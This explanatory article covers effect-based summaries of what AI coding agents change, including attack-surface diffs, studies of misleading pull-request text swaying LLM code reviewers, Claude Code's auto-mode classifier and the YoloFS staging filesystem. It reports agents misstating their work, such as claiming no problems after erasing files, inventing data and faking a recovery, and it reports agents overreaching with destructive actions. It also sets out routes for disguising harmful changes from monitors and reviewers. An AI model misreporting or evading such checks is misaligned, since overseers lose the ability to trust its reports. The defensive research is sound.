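# Summarising what an AI agent changed by its effects: permissions, capabilities and net end state

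## What an effect-based change summary contains

AI coding agents are programs, built around a language model, that run commands, edit files and call online services on a person's behalf. An agent may carry out up to several hundred operations for one task, and somebody then has to decide whether to keep the result. Checking every operation would undo much of the point of delegating, so most reviewers start from a prose summary of the change, written by the agent or by another model from the agent's commands, edits and messages. An effect-based summary is an alternative that a separate program computes from what the change did, or from what analysis shows it made possible. The program does not use any statement by the change's author as evidence.

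Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing build (the automated process that turns source code into a running program). The build passes again, and the agent reports "updated build configuration". An effect-based summary of the same task might instead have five lines.

- Network: the build contacted one outbound host that it had not contacted before, `assets.example.net`.
- Access: the role `build-runner` can now read every file in the company's release storage. Before, it could only add files to one folder.
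- Credentials: a build script read one credential file, `.env`.
- Code: a chain of function calls now leads from an incoming web request to a command that starts a shell, a program that runs whatever commands it receives.
- Files, start against end: `build.yml` and `server/upload.py` differ, `scripts/fetch.sh` is new.

The agent's sentence is true, but it would be true whether all five lines applied or none did. The five lines do not establish that anything is wrong, since the new host may be a mirror for software packages and the build may need the wider role. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about deletion, which one user may have requested and another would regard as a disaster. An effect-based summary changes only the information the reviewer sees and leaves the judgement to the reviewer.

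An agent's written summary can mislead even when the agent is honest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, describes a project with a malicious dependency, a piece of outside code the project relies on. When the agent runs an ordinary build command, the dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to remote machines, and edits the user's shell configuration. Nothing in the command's text reveals this, so neither the agent nor the user knows it happened, and the agent would still write "updated build configuration". In one of the collected reports, an agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Researchers call a gap between description and code "message-code inconsistency", and *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored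 Pull Requests* (2026) looks for it in the proposed changes that agents submit to software projects.

### The delta, and what it depends on

Every line in the example reports a delta: something that is present after the change and was absent before it, or the reverse. In set notation,

$$\Delta^{+} = F(\text{after}) \setminus F(\text{before}), \qquad \Delta^{-} = F(\text{before}) \setminus F(\text{after}).$$

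The sign $\setminus$ gives the members of the left-hand set that are missing from the right-hand set, and F is a procedure that turns a system into a set of facts. Suppose F lists the hosts that a build contacts. If it returns two hosts before the repair and the same two plus `assets.example.net` after it, then $\Delta^{+}$ contains only `assets.example.net`, however many connections the build made. The reverse difference, $\Delta^{-}$, also matters because a change can do harm by removing a firewall rule or an audit log. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula for $\Delta^{+}$ to two versions of a software package.

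The design of F determines in advance what the summary can show. If F records only that the role `build-runner` exists, the sets before and after are identical, and the summary omits the widening of the role. If F records every process number and temporary file name, the delta includes many differences that two runs of an unchanged build would also produce. F therefore has to be detailed enough to capture the changes that matter and reduce everything else to a standard form.

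The baseline is the earlier state, version or policy on the "before" side of the formula. It should date from before the author under review changed anything, and the same procedure should produce both the before and after sets. Anything harmful already in the baseline cancels out, so an empty delta means "no worse than before" rather than "safe". Calling a behaviour new requires a defensible baseline, and Jandali and colleagues reserve the word for controlled comparisons.

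An effect-based summary also needs an observer, the software that collects the facts. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a monitor that the agent's own authority cannot modify. It distinguishes Req(*a*), the protected effects that an action *a* requests, from Eff(*S*, *a*), the effects that the action produces when it runs in state *S*. The monitor's guarantee holds only while Eff(*S*, *a*) lies inside Req(*a*). A tool that has changed since its last inspection may do more than the call to it suggests, so a change that the monitor did not detect can break the guarantee. In a summary, a list of what the agent requested is therefore a poor substitute for a list of what happened.

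An effect-based summary needs a coverage statement because no instrument observes everything. The statement describes what the instrument observed, what it omitted and what it could not observe. Wu and colleagues include one in their reports, with counts of observed, included and omitted events in each category.

### Attack surfaces and Microsoft's before-and-after scans

Security engineers were comparing systems in this way long before coding agents existed. In early 2003 Michael Howard, a security program manager at Microsoft, wanted to measure how much more secure a product in development was than the one already on sale, but the academics he consulted could not tell him how. Because nobody can count undiscovered flaws, Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, counted the features through which attackers had usually got in. His list for Windows had 17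 entries, including open network sockets, services running with full system privileges, an enabled guest account and weak access lists on files. Each had a weight between 0.1 and 1.0, and the weighted sum was 348.9 for Windows 2000 and 173.9 for Windows Server 2003. Howard conceded that this figure, which measures exposure, does not represent the quality of the code.

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, gave the idea a formal footing. They model a system as a state machine: a set of states, some of them initial, with a set of actions and the transitions that the actions cause. Its behaviour, Beh, is the set of all sequences of states and actions that it can run through. Vulnerabilities then come out of a set difference,

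$$Vul = Beh(\text{Actual}) - Beh(\text{Intend}),$$

the sequences that the real system permits and the intended one does not. Here the baseline is a specification. Complete specifications of intended behaviour are scarce, though, and the paper's practical measure compares versions of one system, in the same environment and against the same assumed adversary. The authors warn against using it to rank Windows against Linux, since the lists of features and the threats both differ.

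They also conclude that counts for each class of feature mean more than the overall number. Two systems can have equal totals but no weaknesses in common, for example if one has *N* instances of one weakness and the other has *N* instances of a different one. Howard's sum also could not distinguish a socket opened by an administrator-level service from one opened by an ordinary service. These are good reasons to give a reviewer five separate lines instead of a risk score.

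*Attack Surface*, a later magazine article by Howard, already contains something close to the five-line summary. It compares a product's baseline with its state a month later. TCP ports fell from three to two, UDP ports rose from one to two, services rose from two to three, and an application account appeared where there had been none. Beside each row, Howard writes what a reviewer should want to know, such as which functionality opened the new port and whether it authenticates its callers. The new account belongs to the administrators group, which a count of accounts alone would not have revealed.

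Microsoft later automated the comparison in a free tool, Attack Surface Analyzer, releasing a beta in January 2011, version 1.0 in 2012 and an open-source rewrite for Windows, Linux and macOS in 2019. Microsoft's *Attack Surface Analyzer Verifies Your Application for Security Issues* (2011) offered the tool to developers, system administrators, auditors and people investigating break-ins, though investigators needed a scan from when the machine was first set up. Microsoft's *Announcing new Attack Surface Analyzer 2.0* (2019) explains that such a tool is useful because most installers need elevated privileges, which let them change a system's configuration in ways its owner did not want. Someone who lets a coding agent work on their machine faces much the same risk, but the agent may work for hours rather than run once like an installer.

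To use Attack Surface Analyzer, the user scans the machine, installs the software, scans again with the same collectors and compares the two results (Acosta, 2019, *Announcing Attack Surface Analyzer 2.0*). Version 1.0 called the two scans the "baseline" and the "product scan" (Whitney, *Utility Spotlight*). Acosta recommends starting from a clean system, though the tool does not require one. According to the current documentation, Microsoft's *Attack Surface Analyzer*, the tool compares the file system, user accounts, services, network ports, certificates, firewall settings and several Windows-specific stores, among other things.

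Two snapshots can show that a product left no unexpected account or open port behind, but not what it did between the two scans. Acosta's suggestion that the output can serve as evidence to auditors that a product "does only what it claims" is therefore too strong.

### What is different, what happened, what has become possible

The last point generalises. The lines of an effect-based summary hold facts of different kinds, and no single instrument can establish them all.

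The net end-state delta is the difference between the state before the whole task and the state after it, so if an agent creates forty temporary files and then deletes them, none of them appears. Two snapshots are enough to compute it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on business software, writes it as Diff(*S*₀, *S*₁), the records inserted, deleted and updated across all database tables between the initial state and the final one. The benchmark grades agents on this delta and ignores their action logs, and an agent fails a task if the delta includes any change the task did not call for. The benchmark can be this strict because its designers specified in advance which changes each task should produce. A reviewer of everyday work has no such list and must judge whether each change in the delta was appropriate.

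*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) similarly compares the final database with a reference state for each of 507 cases of office work. It adds further checks because some requirements can't be verified from the database.

A transient effect is something that happened but leaves no difference in the end state, such as reading a key or sending a packet. It can still be serious because, as Zhong and colleagues put it, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". An instrument must record the effect as it happens. One common method is to trace system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or a connection. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that proposes to run a script called `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests a routine dependency check. The script changes no file, and its net end-state delta is empty. The trace shows that it read the protected `.env` file,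 wrote some output, and then tried to reach three network endpoints sixteen times each, failing because its sandbox had no network. A list of changed files would have been correctly empty, but it would have falsely reassured the reviewer.

Recording can also miss changes, at least when it captures only the agent's requests. In an audit of agents on business platforms, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examines what each agent issued and what the platform returned, and points out that this differs from the final state of the environment. On a platform with automatic business rules, one write can trigger changes to records that the agent never mentioned. A summary therefore needs both a recording and a comparison of the states before and after. Attack Surface Analyzer offers both only for the file system, where a user can choose a static snapshot or live monitoring.

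What has become possible is a different matter again, because nothing need have happened yet. A permission is an action that an access-control system allows an identity to take on a resource. Howard and colleagues represent permissions as a relation,

$$Access \subseteq Principals \times Res \times Rights,$$

that is, a set of triples, each naming a user or process, a resource and a right, with room for a fourth entry that holds conditions. In the build example, the widened role adds one triple for every file in the release storage. The edit that did it may have been a single character in a policy, so the length of the edit is no guide to the size of the grant. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, for this reason, compares the sets of access that two policies allow and not their wording.

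A capability here is a privileged kind of operation that code can perform, such as opening a network connection or starting a process. Security writers also use the word for a grant of authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) defines a capability as a pair (*e*, φ) of an effect type and a rule about which arguments it covers, held by the software around the agent, which is much closer to a permission. Distinguishing capabilities from permissions is useful because code may be able to open a connection under an identity that has no permission to do so, and a role may carry a permission that no code uses. Serious damage often requires both. A change to a role and a change to a program, made on different days, can each look harmless but be dangerous together, and a summary that covers only one of them will miss the danger.

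A reachable code path links a capability to the outside world. It is a chain of function calls from an entry point to a given operation. Program analysis can find such chains without running the code, but it also finds some that would never run in practice.

Sorted in this way, the five lines of the build example call for at least four instruments:

| Line in the example | Kind of fact | What can establish it |
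|---|---|---|
| New outbound host | Transient effect | A record of connections, in a build before the change and a build after it |
| Widened role | Newly possible (permission) | A comparison of the access that the old and new policies allow |
| Credential file read | Transient effect | A trace of file reads while the task runs |
| Path from web request to shell | Newly possible (reachable code) | An analysis of call chains in both versions |
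| Net list of changed files | Net end state | Two snapshots of the file system |

The outbound host could arguably be listed elsewhere. The connection itself left nothing behind. If `fetch.sh` contacts the host on every future build, the lasting change is the script, which is in the list of files.

### Three routes to disguise

Suppose the author of the build repair means harm, or is following instructions from someone who does. If the reviewer sees a prose summary, the author can disguise a harmful change as harmless with almost no effort. Writing "Updated build configuration" is no harder than writing an honest account, and the change remains just as harmful.

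An effect line gives the author less room to mislead. The claim to be tested is that the author can disguise a harmful change only by altering its effect, hiding the effect from the instrument, or doing harm that no line measures. If this is right, the value of a structured summary depends on how hard each of these is to do.

An agent that alters an effect to change the summary is often doing what a reviewer would want. If it leaves `.env` alone, the summary has no credential line, but the agent has no credential either. Some parts of an effect can be easy to alter, though. Whoever writes a change picks the names of its hosts, scripts and roles, and can choose an unremarkable one such as `assets.example.net`. Even the strictest summary that reports a "new outbound host" therefore includes a name the author chose. Wu and colleagues evidently take this seriously, because they tell the model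 that approves commands not to follow any instructions it finds in effect records.

An author can hide an effect if it occurs at a time or in a place that the instrument does not record, or if the harmful element was already in the baseline. The summary then contains no false statements, but it omits the effect. A reviewer who takes that omission as evidence of safety has false assurance, the belief that something is safe or unchanged when it is not. The coverage statement exists to prevent this. Wu and colleagues likewise warn their approver that a command is not shown to be safe merely because the trace recorded no network connection or credential read.

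F doesn't show harm that none of its lines measure. Howard noticed a similar problem in 2003, when he wrote that a product's designers could skew his figures by putting several functions behind one counted point. He hoped that software engineers were "beyond such silly games", which was reasonable to hope of colleagues at Microsoft but not of an adversary. In the build example, the edit to `server/upload.py` might make the server accept files it should refuse, without adding a new host, role, credential or path to a shell. The list of changed files would include `server/upload.py` either way, so the reviewer would have to open the file to find out.

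## How an author's text sways reviewers of a change

A misleading description hides what a change does only if reviewers act on it. Several studies from 2026 give an idea of how often they do. Most of the reviewers in these studies are language models, which many software projects now use to check proposed changes before accepting them.

### How often agents' descriptions disagree with their code

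An agent that announces "No problems occurred" after erasing a file is only an anecdote. For a rate, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* covers 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, submitted with a title and a description. The researchers gave each one a similarity score,

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t,$$

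in which $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed, $s_f$ whether the change touches the kinds of file that the description mentions, and $s_t$ whether the wording fits the type of task. They counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below it. The rate ran from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

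The true share is probably higher than 1.7%. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the score flagged only 55% of the ones they judged misaligned. About a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false positives. The 1.7% also excludes partly accurate descriptions.

The annotators sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes that the code did not contain. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% were placeholder text. Understatement matters more here than invented changes, because a reviewer who trusts the description has no reason to look for what it omits. Among refactoring changes, which are supposed to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, understatement was the most common type, at 40.5%.

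Projects accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Many of the mismatched ones may have been unfinished, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers notice bad descriptions. More than half of them came from Copilot, whose acceptance rate in that group was 3.4%, and the researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and work-in-progress markers.

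In any case, the score could not have detected a description written to hide what a change does. "Updated build configuration" is short, names the right kind of file and fits a maintenance task, so with a small edit it would score well whatever the new build step did.

### The same code with different text around it

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how text affects a model's verdict on code by changing only the words that came with it. They showed eight language models one function at a time and asked whether the function was safe or vulnerable. The C and C++ set had 435 vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each. The Java and Python sets had 2,212 vulnerable functions and no repaired ones. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open-weight models.

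The researchers tested three kinds of cue, each in a reassuring and an alarming version:

- Author: the code came from a principal security engineer, or from a newly hired junior developer.
- Framing: the prompt stressed the delays that false alarms cause, or the breach that a missed flaw can cause.
- Earlier result: an automated analysis had marked the code safe, or had marked it vulnerable.

They also tried a second wording of each cue to check that the results did not depend on one phrase. A change's author would not normally write the instructions in the framing cue, but the same sentence can appear in a pull request's description. The third cue concerns a tool's verdict, and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) likewise found that false tool evidence sways models.

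Recall, R, is the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags. The researchers defined susceptibility to a cue as the gap in recall between its two versions, relative to recall under a neutral prompt:

$$\frac{|R_{\text{alarming}} - R_{\text{reassuring}}|}{R_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

Across the models, it averaged 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for an earlier result and 18.4% for the author. Of the 144 recall gaps measured, 133 were statistically significant. In one of the larger gaps, LLaMA 3.3 flagged 52% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions under the neutral prompt and 11% when the prompt mentioned the downsides of false alarms.

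The stated author did not affect every model as expected. GPT-5.2 found more flaws when the prompt named a security expert as the author. On the C and C++ functions, the same cue barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall results, because opposite changes cancelled out. The model judged 12 vulnerable functions safe only when the prompt named the expert, and 15 only when it named the junior developer.

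Shahriar and colleagues argue that these effects are bias, even though inexperienced programmers may well write more flawed code and a careful reviewer could reasonably look harder at theirs. Looking harder, they reply, should not produce more false alarms, and the cues did. The cues mostly changed how readily a model raised an alarm. When a cue raised recall by ten points, it also raised the share of repaired functions that the model wrongly flagged by about ten points (the fitted slope was 0.994). In nine cases the expert's name moved GPT-5.2 from "safe" to a correct verdict of "vulnerable", but the model identified the real flaw in only two of them.

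Even under the neutral prompt, the verdicts depended little on the code. GPT-5.2 flagged 90% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions and 86% of the repaired ones. Across most conditions, only about half of a model's alarms were correct, which is what random flagging would achieve on a set that is half vulnerable. A reviewer with firmer grounds for its verdict might be harder to sway. The results by type of flaw fit this explanation. The author cue shifted recall by an average of 17 points for flaws that a model can find only by reasoning through the program's state, and by 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern.

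### Instructions to ignore the text

The simplest defence against misleading text is to tell the model to disregard it. Shahriar and colleagues tested this on a simulated review tool. They took the vulnerable functions that each model had correctly flagged when shown no accompanying text, added forged pull-request text that combined the three cues, and counted how many the model now called safe. They then repeated the test with two instructions. The brief one told the model to judge only the code's logic. The detailed one listed the titles, descriptions, commit messages and comments, warned that the submitter had written all of them, and told the model to infer nothing about safety from them.

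| Model | Detections lost, no instruction | With brief instruction | With detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| LLaMA 4 | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |

The detailed instruction worked fairly well for Gemini and GPT-5.2. With it, the open models still lost between 39% and 88% of their detections, and Claude lost more than it did without the instruction. Nobody could have predicted this from the instruction's wording, so a project that relies on such an instruction has to test it on the model it uses.

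The percentages may overstate the effect of the forged cues because the baseline had no accompanying text, and an honest description might also have reduced detections. The models could barely tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones, so many of the original detections were probably easy to reverse.

### A test in which deceptive comments failed

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reached nearly the opposite result. Thornton wrote 100 short samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and prepared versions that differed only in their comments. Some versions had no comments, while others falsely claimed that a security team had already approved the code. Across eight models, the deceptive comments changed the detection rate by at most five percentage points in either direction, and no change was statistically significant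 (all p > 0.21). More elaborate deceptions worked no better than simple ones.

Different models cannot explain the conflict, because both studies tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.3. LLaMA 3.3 detected 72 of Thornton's vulnerabilities without comments and 71 with deceptive ones, yet it lost nearly all its detections in the simulated review tool. Thornton's sample was also large enough to reveal such an effect. Thornton calculated that 100 samples were almost certain to expose a ten-point loss in the commercial models, and most of the losses in the other study were far larger.

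The difficulty of the code is a better explanation. Thornton's samples were 15 to 60 lines long, and ordinary static-analysis tools (programs that look for known flaws without running the code) could detect every flaw in them. The commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws when the code had no comments. A model that recognises a textbook flaw can weigh that evidence against a false comment, whereas a model that can hardly distinguish a broken function from its repaired version has to rely on the text. The kind of text may matter too. If a comment claims that a database query is safe, the model can check the query beside it, but it cannot check a contributor's reputation against the code in the same way.

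Thornton's null result is also narrower than it may seem. All the samples were vulnerable, so the test could not distinguish a model that detected flaws from one that flagged nearly everything. The comments were fixed in advance, while a real adversary could revise them. Individual verdicts also changed more than the total number of detections did. With the deceptive comments present, LLaMA 3.3 changed its verdict on 23 of the 100 samples, but its total barely changed because it lost 12 detections and gained 11. Thornton ran each combination once, so some of those changes may be random.

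Both results can therefore be true. False text can do a lot of harm when a flaw is hard to spot, even if it does little when the flaw is obvious. Someone who wants a harmful change to pass review will presumably avoid obvious flaws.

### Removing the text

An instruction leaves the author's text in the model's input, and the alternative is to remove it. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that automated reviewers missed known vulnerabilities when given favourable descriptions, and that removing the descriptions restored detection in the affected cases.

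Shahriar and colleagues did not test removing the author's text, and the conference committee that accepted their paper listed this among its concerns. Shahriar and colleagues agreed that removal could be a useful defence but argued that it would also take away useful context. A description may explain what a change is for, how it should behave and what it assumes, and a reviewer can't always recover these from the code. Names of authors and branches are easy to drop, but they carried the weakest of the three cues on most models. Removing descriptions and commit messages would help more because they carried the stronger cues, but they also hold most of the useful context.

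Thornton tested removing comments and advises against it because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%. That evidence is thin, because the drop only returned DeepSeek to its score on uncommented code, and Thornton's own test had found no significant difference between those two scores (p = 0.219). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 detected slightly more after the comments were removed.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest an as yet untested compromise in which the model judges security without the description, but sees it when judging whether the code does what its author intended. Effect-based summaries suit this approach. In the build example, the reviewer would first see that the change widened the role's access, and only then read the agent's explanation of why the build needed it and check that explanation against the change.

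### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic uses a version of this idea in Claude Code, its widely used coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked the user to approve each command or file edit, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a language-model classifier makes these decisions instead. File reads and searches skip the classifier. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder before they run.

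The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the exact commands and any text the agent writes to a file. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the descriptions attached to its commands, because the agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed to it. Anthropic also removes everything the commands return, because hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files enter the conversation that way.

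Anthropic compared this selection with others. Adding the agent's messages and the command output made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages are also prose, but the classifier is not reviewing the user, and it cannot tell what the user authorised without them.

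The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The more important test used 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached while trying to help, and the classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then treated something the user said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. A report of effects alone would not have prevented these errors, because the uncertainty was about what the user had meant.

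People did much worse in a later study of 1,053 paid testers, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary approval request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, although the full command was on the screen. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to be careful. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

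### A command is still text

Auto mode ignores what the agent says about a command, but the agent also wrote the command. Anthropic partly addressed this by instructing the classifier to assess an action's real effect, not its surface wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has the script's contents from the earlier tool call.

The classifier has no such record of a program that somebody else wrote. The agent can print the file before running it, but the classifier then receives the command that printed the file and not the contents, because auto mode strips all command output. This keeps hostile instructions from reaching the classifier, but it also removes the best available evidence of what the program does.

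Wu and colleagues describe two tasks in which this mattered. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`. The agent inspected some files and ran the command, which auto mode allowed because it was exactly what the user had requested. The compiled program also overwrote the source code in `src/app.js` with a comment. In the other task, a database migration that the user had asked for also deleted three tables. The agent wrote nothing false in either case. An agent that knew what the programs would do could have issued the same commands, and the classifier could not have detected the difference.

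Anthropic has since started giving the classifier some facts that the agent does not write. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the current status of the project's files, and before the agent uploads code, it is told whether the destination is public or private. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after changes that mainly added such context, and Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These facts are much harder for an agent to misstate than a description. But Anthropic has to decide in advance which facts to collect for which commands, and neither the file status nor the upload destination would have shown what `./tool` was about to do to `src/app.js`.

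## YoloFS: the net file changes of a whole agent session

Auto mode's classifier could not determine what `./tool` would do to `src/app.js`, because it received only the command. The filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, carries out every change that any program makes to a file. Zhong and colleagues used this fact to build YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that holds back an agent's file changes during a session and shows the user the net difference before any change reaches the real files. The name alludes to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without asking for approval.

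### 290 reports of agents misusing files

The researchers based the design on their study of 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of software flaws. The reports cover 13 agent products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, used an agent to label all 290, then reviewed its labels and refined the label definitions.

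Of the 290 reports, 158 describe actual harm and 49 describe a working attack. The impact figures exclude the other 83, which describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 included cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42% of these cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Where the reports made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases ended in permanent loss of some or all data.

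In their April 2026 preprint, Zhong and colleagues identify 152 cases in which the agent's reaction is known. In 68% of these the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, in 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it misstated what had happened. One agent claimed to have fixed 15 of 15 bugs after making up data, and another passed off old files as a recovery of work it had deleted. The researchers call these misstatements lying, although a public report can rarely establish what the agent had noticed. The cause hardly matters to a reviewer, because in 79% of these cases the agent's own account would probably have omitted or misstated the harm. *Agents of Chaos*, a separate study from February 2026, also describes agents that reported a task complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

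These percentages are shares of reported cases, not rates at which agents fail. Silent harm is probably more common than the sample suggests, because people report what they notice. In 83% of the cases where it is known whether the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it at once. Only 8% involved harm that the affected user never noticed, and security researchers reported those cases.

Existing undo features miss much of the damage. The preprint attributes 65% of it to shell commands, but three of the six agent products examined could roll back only edits made with their built-in tools, and Codex had no rollback. YoloFS's *Study breakdown* counts 22 reports of rollback features failing to track changes made through the shell.

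### Staging, the journal and replay

YoloFS stages every change an agent makes, storing it separately from the real files until the user accepts it. The agent sees its own changes as though they were real, so it can go on building and testing. If the agent worked on the real files and a separate program compared them with a copy afterwards, any damage would already have happened by the time the user saw the list of changes.

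YoloFS stages changes using two structures. The flat file store is a folder that holds the contents of every file the agent has changed or created, each named by a number instead of its path. The override tree, which the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps in memory, maps each affected path to its current contents. An entry can point to a numbered file in the store, to a location in the original filesystem, or to nothing if the agent has deleted the file. If a path has no entry, YoloFS uses the original file.

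Because contents and paths are separate, a rename only changes entries in the tree. OverlayFS, a standard Linux tool that places a writable layer over read-only files, normally has to copy a whole file to rename it, which would be slow for an agent that moves large files.

A third structure, the session journal, makes the net summary possible. The kernel adds a record to this append-only file whenever the override tree changes. Each record stages, deletes or renames a path. The kernel never reads the journal. When the user asks for a review, a separate command-line program replays the records in order, rebuilds the override tree and compares each path in it with the original filesystem. It then lists the files added, modified, deleted and renamed. In the notation for deltas, the original filesystem supplies F(before), and the rebuilt view supplies F(after).

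The user can then commit the changes, abort the session or leave everything staged for later. Committing applies each path's final entry to the real files. Aborting clears the store and the journal and leaves the real files unchanged.

The agent can do neither. YoloFS runs the agent's commands with its own view as their root filesystem, and the kernel rejects commit requests from inside that view. An agent that could commit might make harmful changes permanent before anyone had seen them. The next comparison would also start from files that already contained the agent's changes.

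### Six system calls, worked through

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the method with a directory `a/` that contains three files, `x`, `y` and `z`. An agent's program makes six system calls:

| Call | Meaning | Journal record | Override tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `open(a/x, O_TRUNC)` | Open `x` and empty it | Stage `a/x` as file 1 | `a/x` points to file 1, which is empty |
| 2. `write()` | Write new contents | None | No change, but file 1 now has contents |
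| 3. `unlink(a/y)` | Delete `y` | Delete `a/y` | `a/y` points to nothing |
| 4. `rename(a/x, a/y)` | Rename `x` to `y` | Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` points to file 1, `a/x` to nothing |
| 5. `mkdir(c/)` | Create a directory | Stage `c/` as file 2 | `c/` points to file 2, an empty directory |
| 6. `rename(a/, c/b/)` | Move `a/` into `c/` as `b/` | Rename `a/` to `c/b/` | `c/b/` points to the original `a/`, and `a/` to nothing |

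Call 2 adds no record because `a/x` already points to file 1 and the program writes directly to that file. Call 6 moves the entries for `x` and `y` along with their directory. The real `a/` and its three files remain unchanged throughout.

Replaying the five records produces this tree:

```
a/         nothing
c/         file 2 (new directory)
  b/       the original a/
    x      nothing
    y      file 1
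```

The review program now compares the tree with the original files. The path `c/b/` takes its contents from the original `a/`, and nothing remains at `a/`, so the directory has moved. The original directory had an `x`, and the tree has nothing there, so the agent deleted `x`. It also had a `y`, which now points to file 1, so the agent modified `y`. The file `z` has no entry of its own, so it is unchanged in its new location. The net result of the six calls is a new parent directory `c/`, one directory renamed, one file deleted and one file modified.

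The comparison goes by path, so "modified" means only that a path has different contents than it had before. The original contents of `y` are gone, and the file now at that path began as `x`, but the list does not show where the new contents came from.

### Whole-session and per-command reports

Netting is most useful when a harmful change builds up over many steps. A reviewer who saw only call 4, a rename, would have little reason to ask what happened to the old `y`. The net result lists `y` on its own line, so the reviewer can compare its old and new contents. Similarly, if an agent edits `server/upload.py` thirty times, the net list has one entry for the combined edit, while a step-by-step account would show thirty fragments that might each look trivial.

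But a net list omits the order of events, so the result above doesn't show whether the agent deleted `y` before or after it rewrote `x`. It also omits intermediate states. If an agent turns off a check, runs the build and turns the check back on, the configuration file is the same at the end as at the start, so the list has no line for it. Transient effects such as reads and network traffic are missing too. A read adds no record because it does not change the override tree, and network traffic does not pass through the filesystem.

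YoloFS uses snapshots to recover the order of changes and many of the intermediate states. By default, it takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal, so the records between two consecutive markers belong to one command. Each marker also raises a generation number. If a later command writes to a file staged under an earlier number, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one.

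The review program can report on one command without replaying the whole session, because each record of a change also stores what the path pointed to beforehand. A path's first record in the command gives its state when the command began, and replaying the command's records gives its state at the end. If the agent had made calls 1 to 4 in one command and calls 5 and 6 in another, the first report would list `x` as deleted and `y` as modified, and the second would list a new directory and a move. Each command's report still shows only net changes, so a file that one build script creates and deletes appears in neither the command report nor the session report, although its records remain in the journal.

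*ShellVis* (2026), a tool for people who write shell scripts, makes a similar distinction. An earlier program called `try` summarises what a whole script did to the filesystem. *ShellVis* adds each command's filesystem changes, its output and any changes to the script's variables.

The agent also sees the per-command report and can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong, which Zhong and colleagues call "travel". Rollback in some older filesystems, such as ZFS, discards everything after the restored snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned records in its journal and adds a marker for the return, because a user may want to know about a harmful command even if the agent has undone its effects and they no longer appear in the net list.

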